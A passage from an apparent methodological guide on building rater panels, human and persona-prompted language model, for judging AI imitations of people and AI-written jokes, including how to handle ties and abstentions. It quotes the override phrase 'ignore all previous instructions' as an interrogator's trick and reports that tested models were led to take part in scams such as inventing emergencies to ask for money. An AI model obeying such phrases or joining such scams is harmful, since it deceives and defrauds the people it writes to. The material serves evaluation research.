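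The two studies also differ on trick commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Interrogators who used them were among the most accurate in Jones and Bergen's experiments, but Shi and colleagues found the commands unreliable. Jones and Bergen point out that those interrogators may simply have been more skilled.

A designer should also distinguish between detecting a machine and judging how well it imitates someone. An interrogator who types nonsense may expose the machine, but this doesn't show whether its ordinary messages sound like the person it is imitating.

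### People whom a joke targets

Unlike interrogators, who have to outwit someone, members of a targeted group only have to report their reaction, which may be laughter. They belong on the panel because they might recognise a coded insult that others miss, and because a cruel joke would harm them most.

The studies of humour and offence described earlier give only indirect evidence about how these raters differ from others. Meaney and colleagues compared men with women, so their results don't show how blind people would rate a joke about blind children. Pandita and colleagues compared political groups, but they studied online comments rather than jokes.

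With evidence this thin, a designer shouldn't assume that people in the group will be offended, or that one person who isn't offended speaks for the rest. It is better to recruit several members and ask them the same questions as everyone else. If the designer tells a deaf woman that she is there to represent deaf people, she may predict what others would object to instead of saying whether she laughed. The question about group membership, like the one about political leaning, belongs in the screening survey.

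### Raters told to find fault

None of the imitation and Turing-test experiments above compared fault-finders with raters given neutral instructions, so they offer little direct evidence about this role. Shi and colleagues' raters knew they might be talking to an AI and rejected the real person 29% of the time. Raters told to find fault would probably reject genuine messages even more often.

The designer can check this by mixing genuine messages with the imitations. If a fault-finder objects to 80% of the imitations but also to 70% of the genuine messages, most of the objections come from the instructions. Randomly assigning raters to neutral or fault-finding instructions would show how large this effect is.

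Even a rater who is biased towards finding faults can produce a useful list, and other raters can then judge which faults matter. For example, a stranger may point out that an imitation of someone uses too many emojis, but only a person who texts with them can say whether that is a mistake or a good likeness.

### When to use each kind of rater

Relatives and friends are the right judges when an imitation will write to people who know the person, but they should know the person through the medium the imitation will use. For an assistant that answers a manager's emails, the raters should be colleagues who often get emails from her, even if her husband knows her much better. The designer should record how often each rater reads the person's messages as well as how close the two are, because texting frequency, but not closeness, predicted accuracy in *IMPersona*.

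Strangers are suitable raters when the audience will also be strangers, for example if a museum wants visitors to talk to an imitation of a dead poet. Strangers can judge whether the imitation is engaging and believable. The museum still needs a scholar or a relative to judge whether it is faithful, because visitors might prefer a smoother version of the poet.

Interrogators are useful when users will have a reason to test the system, but less suitable for estimating the risk of fraud. Shi and colleagues got the models they tested to take part in scams, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money. A mother who receives such a message isn't expecting a test, so experiments with suspicious raters may underestimate how often she would believe it. Wellyanto and colleagues came closer to this situation by hiding the AI's involvement until the end. When they then asked the 20 friends whether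 any player might have been an AI, only six said they had suspected it. Such an experiment needs ethical approval, and the researchers must tell participants the truth afterwards.

Members of a targeted group should see jokes about that group before the public does, and political opponents should likewise see political jokes first. Raters instructed to find faults are most useful earlier, while developers can still fix what they find. Their votes shouldn't count towards a final score, because the instructions bias them.

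The results for each role should stay separate because the raters are answering different questions. Friends judge whether a message sounds like the person they know, interrogators judge whether they could tell they were talking to a machine, and people targeted by a joke judge whether it was funny or hurtful. An average of these votes has no clear meaning, and the designer could change it by recruiting more of one kind of rater. Few people know any one person well, so the friends' result will usually come from only a few votes. It should appear as a count, such as 13 of 20, and not only as a percentage.

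## Language models prompted to play the raters

A designer who can't find or afford enough real raters can ask a language model to play them, using a persona prompt such as "Imagine you are a Republican in your sixties". A model can judge thousands of jokes in an afternoon, but its votes are useful only if they resemble those of the people it stands in for. Several experiments have found that describing those people in the prompt does little to make the model's votes resemble theirs.

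### How to build a simulated panel

*Crowd Score* (Góes, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) described an early method. It used GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to judge 52 jokes written in response to 13 headlines. Each headline had one joke from a professional comedian, one from GPT-3 and one from each of two versions of a joke-writing program. People had already rated all 52 from 1 (not a joke) to 4 (very good joke).

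Góes and colleagues first had to word the question, which asked GPT-3 to call each joke "funny" or its opposite. They tried eight words for the opposite on the four jokes that people liked best and the four they liked least. GPT-3's accuracy, averaged across good and bad jokes, was 88% with "boring" but only 62% with "dumb". On all 52 jokes, it was 70% with "boring" and 60% with "not funny". The 52 include the eight jokes used to choose the word, so the figure for "boring" is slightly inflated.

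The second step was a persona prompt instructing GPT-3 to answer as a person who enjoys one of four types of humour. Affiliative humour is friendly and tolerant, self-enhancing humour makes people feel good about themselves, aggressive humour uses teasing and ridicule, and self-defeating humour is making fun of oneself to amuse others. Each persona then voted on each joke.

Góes and colleagues next had GPT-3 explain step by step why that kind of person would find the joke funny or boring. They requested the explanation after the vote, so it was a justification and not the reasoning that produced the vote. They then asked GPT-3 whether the explanation really accounted for the vote, and discarded the vote if the answer was no. For example, one persona voted "funny" for a joke about stolen handbags, but then explained that someone who enjoys aggressive humour would find the joke boring.

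The last step was to add up the remaining votes, counting "funny" as 1 and "boring" as 0, which gave each joke a score from 0 to 4. The scores broadly followed the human ratings.

The audit removed 14% of the votes, and a human expert thought about 40% of those should have counted. The scores followed the human ratings slightly more closely when every vote was included. Because the score is a count of "funny" votes, removing one lowers the joke's score by a point, but removing a "boring" vote has no effect. Dividing the number of "funny" votes by the number of votes left would avoid this.

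The aggressive and self-defeating personas rated more of the jokes as funny than the other two did. Góes and colleagues had expected this, because all the jokes were of those two types. But they had no ratings from people who enjoy aggressive humour, so the experiment shows that the persona prompts changed the votes but not whether those changes match how real people differ.

### Whether a persona matches the group it names

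Testing how well a model plays a rater from a particular group requires ratings from real members of that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used 43,402 ratings from 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education. They rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were or how intimate tweets were, on a five-point scale. The researchers gave the same texts to 23 models, first with no persona and then with prompts naming one or two characteristics, such as "woman" or "Black woman".

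The researchers compared the full spread of ratings because an average can hide disagreement. Four men and four women rated an angry comment about laws on women's bodies, and both groups had the same average. All the men chose the second-lowest or middle rating, while two of the women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest.

A model's probabilities for the five ratings can be compared with the shares of a group's raters who chose each one. Starting from the lowest rating, both sets of figures are added up cumulatively, and the similarity score is

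1 − (sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares) / 4.

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale. For the angry comment, the women's cumulative shares at the first four points are 50%, 50%, 75% and 75%. When Llama 70B was prompted to answer as a woman, its shares were 84%, 97%, 99% and 100%. The gaps add up to 1.30 out of a possible 4, which gives a score of about 0.67. When prompted to answer as a man, the model scored 0.91 against the men.

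Without a persona, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people. Persona prompts improved the match for 10 of 11 base models, which are trained only to predict text. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, meaning they have been further trained to follow requests. Of 12 such models, persona prompts helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

Persona prompts had a near-zero average effect on instruction-tuned models, but the effect differed between groups. The prompts moved the models' ratings closer to those of White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, and further from those of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. The largest drops were on offensiveness, where the match with Black raters fell by 0.074 and the match with Black women by 0.087. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent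 to moving about 30% of the model's ratings one point further from the group's.

The next table shows what went wrong. Its figures are average offensiveness ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Group | How far its real raters were from the overall average | How far the persona prompt moved instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
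| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but prompting the model to answer as a Black person exaggerated the difference by about half. Women hardly differed from the average, yet the prompt to answer as a woman raised the offensiveness ratings. For politeness, the prompt to answer as an Asian person raised the ratings, although Asian raters gave below-average ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts bring out stereotypes.

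A persona can also appear to work because it corrects an error unrelated to its group. Without personas, the models rated the emails' politeness at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Most persona prompts raised the models' ratings and so brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of 11 moved the ratings in the direction that their group differed from everyone else.

Larger models matched people better overall, but persona prompts helped them no more than they helped smaller ones. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the study doesn't cover the most capable models. Each text also had only about six ratings, so the spread of one group's ratings for a text often comes from just two or three people. Averages over thousands of texts are much steadier.

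Persona prompts have not helped models much with judging humour either. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote nine persona prompts and tested each on 200 pairs of captions from The New Yorker's contest. Voters had ranked one caption in each pair in the top ten and the other around 1,000th, and the model had to pick the higher-ranked one.

GPT-4o chose correctly 73.5% of the time without a persona and between 71.5% and 76.5% with one. The best persona was a white female lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York reading the magazine. Her three-point advantage was six captions out of 200, which could easily be luck, especially for the best of nine attempts. On the full test set, GPT-4o scored only 67.3% with the best persona. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70% with no persona, 67% as the female lawyer and 59% as an otherwise identical male lawyer.

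One prompt told the model to be Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. GPT-4o scored 73.5% with or without this prompt, so naming Mankoff evidently didn't give the model his judgement. Mankoff himself scored about 85%, though on a different set of pairs.

### Giving the model more than a label

Personas may work better if the model has more to go on than a description. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 1,000 personas to rate AI-designed user interfaces. Each persona had personality traits, a decision-making style, an age, an occupation and a level of technical skill. It also had a set of earlier answers to questions about interfaces, and its ratings had to be consistent with those answers.

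Five personas rated each screenshot from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how easy the interface was to use and how much control it gave the user. They then saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. The final score was a weighted average, with each persona's weight proportional to

1 + 0.5e + 0.5r,

where e is the persona's expertise and r is how well it represents the people who would use the interface, both from 0 to 1. The most heavily weighted persona could therefore count for at most twice as much as the least.

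Wu and colleagues compared the scores with ratings from real people, five for each of 7,000 screenshots. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Every version used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Correlation with people's average ratings |
|---|---|
| One neutral prompt | 0.716 |
| Average of five neutral prompts | 0.789 |
| Five personas without earlier answers | 0.811 |
| Five personas with earlier answers | 0.891 |
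| The same, with discussion and weighting | 0.922 |

Five personas with only a description did barely better than five neutral prompts. Most of the improvement came from the earlier answers. Simulated people gave those answers, so it is unclear what information they added. They may just have made the model consider more aspects of each interface.

The full method tracked the average person's opinion well, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a persona's opinions matched those of the kind of people it described. For example, personas with strong technical skills ranked the 14 AI designers differently from those with weak skills, particularly on control, and the study didn't check whether real users differ in the same way.

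The result may not carry over to jokes, because people seem to agree more about interfaces than they usually do about humour. A correlation of 0.922 with the average of five people requires that average to have a reliability of at least 0.922², or 0.85. By the reliability formula given earlier, individual raters' scores must have correlated with one another at 0.53 or higher.

A more direct approach is to train the model on the votes of the people it should imitate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions that contest voters had ranked. Its accuracy on new cartoons rose from 67% to 82.4%. Five experts on the contest, including Mankoff, averaged 78% on a smaller sample. On closer pairs, where one caption ranked in the thirties and the other just above 300th, training raised accuracy from 53.9% to 63.2%, and the experts averaged 61.6%.

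Part of this result came from giving the model an explanation of each caption, written by a better reasoning model. Without the explanations, it reached 79.4%. But GPT-4o scored 67% with the same explanations, so training on the voters' choices made the larger difference.

The model was trained only on the combined rankings from The New Yorker's caption contest, so it learned the taste of the voters as a whole and can't predict what women or conservatives among them prefer. To simulate one group, a designer needs to train a model on that group's votes.

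A model may not need thousands of votes if it only has to learn which qualities a group cares about. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of chatbot responses. For each pair, the models chose the better response and judged which one had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and humour.

Models that chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of single qualities. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful, so the models evidently weighed these qualities differently. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices but 92.8% of comparisons of single qualities.

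The 85.9% overstates the agreement because it covers only comparisons in which both models gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places, about 22% of the total. When Cao and colleagues counted unclear answers as a third category, agreement beyond chance was lower for single qualities (a kappa of 0.43) than for overall choices (0.49). The researchers also picked the human cases by hand, choosing them partly because the differences between the responses were easy to see.

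Separating qualities from weights is still useful in practice. Cao and colleagues kept each model's comparisons fixed and used existing preference labels to calculate how much each quality should count. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. This worked better than fine-tuning for all four models they compared when they used 256 labelled pairs from each data source, but fine-tuning worked better for three of the four when they used all the training data.

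A designer could use the same method to learn weights from Republicans' votes instead of prompting a model to play one. Cao and colleagues didn't try this. Their labels came from mixed groups of people, AI systems and standard benchmarks. Few of the responses were jokes.

### Tastes and weaknesses that models share

A panel of several different models may still have similar tastes. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, tested five models from different companies on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. In 4,947 rounds from an online version of the game, each with ten cards to choose from, the models picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choices. Pairs of models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds.

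The low match with people doesn't prove that the models have a poor sense of humour. Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would have chosen the same card. A strategy that ignores the sentence and always picks the card that wins most often in other games matches the human player 19% of the time. People may disagree so much that no judge could do much better.

The models' agreement with one another is harder to explain away. Preferences for certain positions in the list can't have produced much of the agreement as Fettach and colleagues measured it, though they attribute part of it to those preferences and part to preferences for certain topics. All five models did favour some positions. DeepSeek's model often chose the third card, for example, and Grok the last. But the researchers compared one model's choice with another's after reshuffling the cards, so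 two models that both favoured the third position would usually have picked different cards.

Topics are a more convincing explanation. Between 31% and 40% of the choices by Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok involved bodily humour, compared with 21% of people's choices. All the models chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did. A panel of these models would therefore favour some kinds of joke, even though each came from a different company.

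Position still matters when every judge sees the jokes in the same order. A designer who always lists one system's joke first could give that system an unfair advantage. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders.

Information shown beside the text can affect the votes even more. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied three models that return a choice and its probability instead of writing an answer. They gave the models 1,500 pairs of short texts, mostly jokes and puns, and asked which text was funnier. In one test, they added a made-up note that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, but instructed the models to judge only the texts.

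| Change to the request | Perplexity Decider | Jev | Clef Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same request sent again) | 0.08% | 3.15% | 3.02% |
| Swapping the readers' reported preferences | 40.40% | 22.00% | 10.13% |

The figures show how often the model changed its choice. Perplexity Decider almost always repeated its answer to the same request, but it was the most easily swayed by reported popularity. A designer who checks only whether a model gives the same answer twice would miss this weakness.

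Labels on the texts affected the humour votes too. Labelling one text as human-written and the other as AI-generated, instead of the reverse, raised the first text's probability of winning by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. Clef Flash favoured the joke labelled "A" by about 9 points, but when it compared summaries, it favoured "B" by 8. In a test of helpfulness, Clef Flash picked the same response on more than two thirds of the pairs whether it was asked which was more helpful or which was less helpful.

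Ajayi and Mitra found that some models favoured jokes written by models in their own family, and that some favoured longer jokes. They concluded that no model judges humour reliably by default. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that model judges tend to take a side on questions that divide people, even when they can declare a tie.

A simulated panel should therefore exclude the model whose jokes it is judging, and its prompts should omit author names, vote counts and earlier verdicts. Discussion between personas slightly improved the scores for interface designs, but it is risky because other panellists' opinions could sway a persona just as reported popularity does.

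### Why ten personas are not ten raters

Personas played by one language model share the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes, whereas people who rate a joke have different histories. If the model overrates jokes about bodily functions, it may do so whether it is playing a lawyer, a student or a cartoonist.

Suppose that each persona's score for a joke differs from the score its real group would give by an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two personas have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error of k personas is

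σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

If the personas' errors were independent, their correlation r would be 0, and averaging ten personas would reduce the variance to a tenth of σ², the variance for one persona. If r is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55σ², about the same as with 1.8 independent raters. Even a thousand personas would do no better than two independent raters. The 0.5 is made up, and a designer can estimate the real value only by comparing the personas' votes with those of real people.

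Two personas can also agree because a joke is good, which is harmless, but the formula is about mistakes they share. Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest that shared mistakes are common, since persona prompts often pushed ratings in the same direction whichever group they named. In *Crowd Score*, adding an example of a funny joke and an unfunny one to the prompt made GPT-3 more accurate on average, but all four personas then gave similar results.

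Discussion makes the votes even less independent. In the interface study, it cut the spread of ratings within a panel by 53%, and 43% of the panels ended in complete agreement. The discussion partly produced that agreement, so the agreement shouldn't count as evidence that five raters independently reached the same verdict. Wu and colleagues kept the ratings from before the discussion, and any designer using this method should too.

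A designer could collect 10,000 persona votes in an hour and fit a Bradley–Terry ranking with tiny margins of error, but that ranking could still be far from the public's. A huge panel with the wrong mix of people can have the same problem.

### Checking a persona against real people

Before using a persona's votes, a designer should compare them with the votes of real members of the group it represents. This requires recruiting some of the people the simulation was supposed to replace, but they need to rate only a sample of the jokes.

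The sample should contain the same kind of material as the main evaluation, and the people should answer the same question as the model. The designer can use some of the jokes to write and improve the persona prompts, but must hold back the rest until the prompts are final. Otherwise, the designer may choose a prompt that did well by chance, which may be why the female lawyer persona did best.

The model should vote on the held-back jokes once with no persona and once with each persona. A persona is worth using only if it brings the model's votes closer to the group's than they were without it. Suppose 60% of Republicans prefer joke A, and the model gives A a 50% chance with no persona and a 75% chance with the Republican persona. The persona moves the model in the right direction but too far, leaving it off by 15 points instead of 10, so the designer would do better without it.

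The persona should also match its own group better than other groups. If a Republican persona predicts Democrats' votes just as well, it may only have corrected an error common to both groups, as the politeness prompts did. For political jokes, the designer should make this comparison separately for jokes about each party, since real partisan differences can cancel out when all the jokes are pooled.

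The comparison needs to cover many pairs of jokes, because with 25 Republicans, the standard error of the percentage who prefer joke A can be as large as 10 points. Splitting the real raters at random into two halves and comparing their votes gives a rough idea of how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

A persona that passes may still fail on different material or with a new version of the model, so either change calls for a new check. If a persona fails, the designer can still use the votes already collected from real people as the first training data for a model of that group, or report them as they are. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using demographic prompts instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned. A model with no persona can still help weed out weak drafts before real raters see them, if its choices on a sample of drafts agree reasonably well with theirs.

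## Ties, abstentions and refusals

Some raters, whether people or language models, won't choose between two jokes. One finds both equally funny, another thinks both are terrible, and a third doesn't get the reference. A fourth refuses because both jokes are about a disaster that killed someone she knew, and a fifth leaves before answering. If the form records all five as ties, the designer can't tell them apart afterwards.

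| Answer | What it suggests | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good" | The rater sees no difference that matters | Count it as a tie |
| "Both bad" | Neither joke meets the rater's standard | Report it separately, and ask which joke is less bad |
| "I can't judge" | The rater lacks some knowledge | Supply the knowledge or find another rater |
| "I won't judge" | The rater objects to the jokes or to the question | Report it as a finding, by group |
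| No answer | Often nothing about the jokes | Replace it, after checking who skips what |

"Equally good" is a tie, and the last three are abstentions. A rater who answers "both bad" is judging each joke against a standard instead of against the other joke, and may still prefer one of the two.

### What a single button hides

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models, has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of its votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions stayed the same throughout. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the period. For any given pair of models, their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points and the share of ties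 hardly changed.

In 2024, people rejected both answers more often, but when they did pick a winner, they kept choosing the stronger model about two thirds of the time, so they could still tell which answer was better. If ties and rejections had shared one button, an evaluator would have seen more and more people declining to choose, and might have concluded that the models were becoming harder to tell apart.

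The raters seem to have become more demanding as AI improved. When Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. But the researchers identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. They also had only labels describing the questions, not the questions themselves, so voters may have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed.

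A panel that works for several months could drift in the same way. The designer can check by including a few old pairs of jokes in every round. If raters reject those more often than before, their standard has changed. Chen and colleagues tested a related correction, estimating each month's shift from pairs that didn't involve a given model and subtracting it from that model's results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

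HUMAINE, the demographically balanced comparison of AI models, let raters choose only "A", "tie" or "B". Raters chose "tie" 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues give two possible reasons for the 65%. The models may have become equally safe, which would make the votes true ties, or an ordinary conversation may give people little to judge safety by, which would make them abstentions. Someone who asked two models for a curry recipe probably couldn't tell which was more ethical, and could only express that by choosing "tie". A "this didn't come up" button would have separated the two explanations.

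### Who ties

Older people in HUMAINE declared ties more often. The tie rate for the overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. The rate for how well the models performed the task rose from 32% to 39%, while the rate for communication style was between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues think older users find it harder to tell the models apart on usefulness. Older people may also have chosen topics on which the models differed less, or been more willing to admit they saw no difference.

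A rater's own habits predict ties better than age does. Prolific tried to predict whether a person would pick a winner or call a tie. It took random pairs of one tie and one vote for a winner, and measured how often the prediction ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The prediction scored 0.56 without the person's voting history and between 0.65 and 0.70 with it. Even the higher scores are far from certainty, but the improvement suggests that some people are habitually reluctant to choose.

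On a small panel, a few raters who tie on nearly everything can make two jokes look closer than they are. If three out of ten raters do this, a 30% tie rate is weak evidence about any particular pair. The designer should therefore check each rater's tie rate before interpreting the total.

### Davidson's model

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. The statistician Davidson added one in 1970, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives his formulas. Let p and q be the strengths of jokes A and B. (In terms of the scores a and b used earlier, p = exp(a) and q = exp(b).) Then

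P(A wins) = p / (p + q + v√(pq)),

P(B wins) = q / (p + q + v√(pq)),

P(tie) = v√(pq) / (p + q + v√(pq)).

The number v describes how readily raters declare a tie. If v is 0, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out. If the jokes are equally strong, the chance of a tie is v / (2 + v), so v = 0.5 gives 20%. If A is four times as strong as B and v is still 0.5, A wins 67% of the time, B wins 17% and they tie 17%.

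Among raters who do choose, A's chance of winning is p / (p + q), as in the basic model. One can therefore picture the rater deciding first whether to choose, and then which joke. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) contrasts this with Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, in which a rater ties when the difference between two items falls below a threshold. That model doesn't split into two steps.

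Petrova and colleagues fitted Davidson's model with a separate v for each quality. If all the AI models they compared had been equally strong, the 65% tie rate on trust would correspond to a v of about 3.7, and the 10% rate on the overall winner to about 0.22. Because people differ in how readily they tie, a designer with enough votes from each rater could also estimate a separate v for each rater.

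### Counting ties without a special model

As a shortcut, many evaluators count each tie as half a win for each side, which makes the result depend on how readily people tie. With v = 0.5, the joke that is four times as strong as its rival gets 67% wins and 17% ties. Its score is therefore 75%, which implies a strength ratio of three to one under the basic model. With v = 2, it gets 44% wins and 44% ties, so its score falls to 67% and the apparent ratio to two to one, although nobody's taste has changed. Dropping the ties would give 80%, or four to one, in both cases.

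Dropping ties is safe only if the raters who tied would, if forced to choose, have split like those who chose. It also discards information, since a pair on which 90% of raters tie is probably closer than one on which 5% do. The simplest remedy is to drop ties when calculating strengths and report the tie rate beside the result.

How ties are counted also affects how many votes a comparison seems to need. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) recalculated the results of close comparisons on Chatbot Arena under three rules. At the tenth percentile, where only a tenth of comparisons were closer, the stronger model's lead over an even split was 13.3 points when ties were dropped, 10.5 when each tie counted as half a vote, and 9.3 when every tie counted against one model. Detecting those leads reliably would take 186, 300 and 385 judgements respectively. The 186 includes only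 votes for a winner, so if a fifth of raters vote for a tie, the designer has to collect about 233 votes.

Very frequent ties can make a ranking unstable. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared programs by how close their outputs came to known correct answers, counting each tie as half a win. When 88% of comparisons were ties, Bradley–Terry separated the programs poorly and needed many more comparisons. When about two thirds were ties, the ranking was stable. The study used no human raters, so these percentages are not thresholds for a panel that judges jokes.

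### Whether a tie means that two outputs are close

In Davidson's model, ties are most common between equals. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned that assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using about 160,000 votes from three Chatbot Arena datasets. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. The usual update after a draw moves the two ratings closer together. When the researchers skipped that update, accuracy rose by 1% to 3% in relative terms, even though they still had to predict draws. For Bradley–Terry on one dataset, it rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes didn't help.

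The gain was largest for Elo, the rating system used in chess (3.0%), and smallest for TrueSkill (0.5%), the only one of the four systems tested that allows for draws by design. The result is therefore better evidence against counting a draw as half a win than against a proper model of ties. Tang and colleagues didn't test Davidson's model.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models gave the same right answer. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws than average, which suggests that people may declare fewer ties when judging jokes than when judging facts. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect, though draws were slightly less common when it was very wide.

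Lee found that the tie rate was much more strongly linked to how evenly matched the two models were. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner, and 21.1% among pairs where neither model got more than 60% of those votes. Across all the pairs, the tie rate tended to fall as the winner's lead grew (correlation −0.575).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, about the rate in Tang and colleagues' data, Davidson's model predicts a tie rate of 34% for models 100 rating points apart, 32% at 200 points and 28% at 300 points. Ties become noticeably rarer only when ratings differ a great deal, so a nearly flat pattern roughly fits Davidson's model. The two studies also measured closeness differently. Lee used the votes between the same two models, while Tang and colleagues used each model's rating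 against all opponents, which is a less direct measure.

Their ties may also differ. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes in Tang and colleagues' data. In Chen and colleagues' data from the same website, 18.7% of votes were "tie" and another 17.0% were "both are bad". Tang and colleagues' draws therefore probably include both kinds of vote, and there is no reason to expect "both are bad" votes to depend on closeness the way true ties do.

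### When a model judge should tie or abstain

Radharapu and colleagues found that model judges tend to take a side even when they can declare a tie, but some prompts make them decline to choose too often. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models each judged 1,000 pairs without seeing any labels. One prompt made them pick a side every time, while two others led them to return "no selection" in 71% to 94% of cases. A model's tie rate may therefore reflect its instructions more than the texts.

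Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that instructions meant to make a judge fairer can make it declare ties too often. Their model judges favoured answers with citations and source labels, even when these added nothing. In one set of pairs with otherwise the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. The researchers then told the judges to ignore citations, using increasingly strict wording.

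A tie was the correct answer for pairs with the same content. For pairs with very slight differences, at least one of two human raters called a tie 96% of the time, and the models called ties about as often under the stricter prompts. Zhao and colleagues call these ties calibrated because the models' uncertainty matched people's.

In a third set of 100 pairs, one answer left out a step in its reasoning. Both human raters preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs, and people tied on the other nine. Under the second-strictest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on 42 pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33. Only about five of each model's ties were on pairs where people had also tied, so the judges no longer registered many of the differences that people could see. A check using only obvious cases would not have revealed this, because accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was simply wrong.

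Removing the citations worked better than telling the judge to ignore them. In a two-step method, a model first turned each answer into a plain record of its content, and a judge then compared the records. Judges picked the better answer at least 96.5% of the time, at five to six times the cost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the records listed missing steps, so the first step may have included some of the judging. The result is another reason to leave authors' names out of a joke panel's prompts rather than tell the judge to disregard them.

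An explicit "N/A" option helps models abstain, but not reliably. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) asked three models to score answers to questions about pictures after removing or changing some of the material. GPT-5 mini chose N/A for 17.2% of items, Qwen3-VL for 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic for 6.5%. GPT-5 mini abstained 87% of the time when both the question and the picture were missing, but only 9% when just the picture was missing. When it did score answers without the picture, its average score was almost as high as when it could see the picture.

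A model might well give a confident answer when asked whether an email sounds like a woman whose writing it has never seen. The designer can test for this by including a few items that nobody could judge, such as an imitation of an invented person. A judge that picks a winner on those items is guessing, and probably guesses on some of the others as well.

Models given two ways to decline may still use neither. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked model judges to check claims against evidence, with separate verdicts for conflicting evidence and for too little evidence. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting, a panel of three models chose a side 18.7% of the time, and four models judging alone did so 21% to 48% of the time. When asked separately whether the evidence conflicted, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had ignored it. Xu argues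 for keeping the two verdicts separate because more evidence can help when there is too little, but not when the judge already has all of it and it conflicts. Similarly, explaining a reference may help a rater who didn't get a joke, but not one who understood both jokes and liked them equally.

Whether more abstention is an improvement depends on its cost. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) defines a loss for judges who can be wrong:

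loss = P(wrong) + c × P(abstain),

where c is the cost of an abstention compared with that of a wrong verdict. Making one model's answers less random cut its wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points and raised its abstentions by 14.7, so its correct verdicts fell by 1.9. The change reduces the loss if c is below 0.87, but given the uncertainty in the estimates, the evidence clearly supports an improvement only below 0.165. The formula suits questions such as which of two emails a person really wrote. It doesn't fit questions of pure taste, since a rater can't be wrong about which joke she enjoyed.

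Models can also abstain and answer in the same response. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed five models towards abstaining. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of its responses, and 60% of all its responses contained both an abstention and an answer. The designer should record the choice and the doubt in separate fields. This also suits human raters who lean towards one option but don't know enough to be sure.

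A refusal differs from both a tie and an abstention. A model may decline to compare two offensive jokes because its developer trained it to avoid such material. If the model was playing a Republican in his sixties, its refusal isn't evidence of what such a man would find funny, and it shouldn't count as a tie vote from him.

### One panel, three verdicts

The treatment of abstentions can decide who wins. Suppose that 100 people compare two political jokes:

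| Raters | Chose A | Chose B | Abstained |
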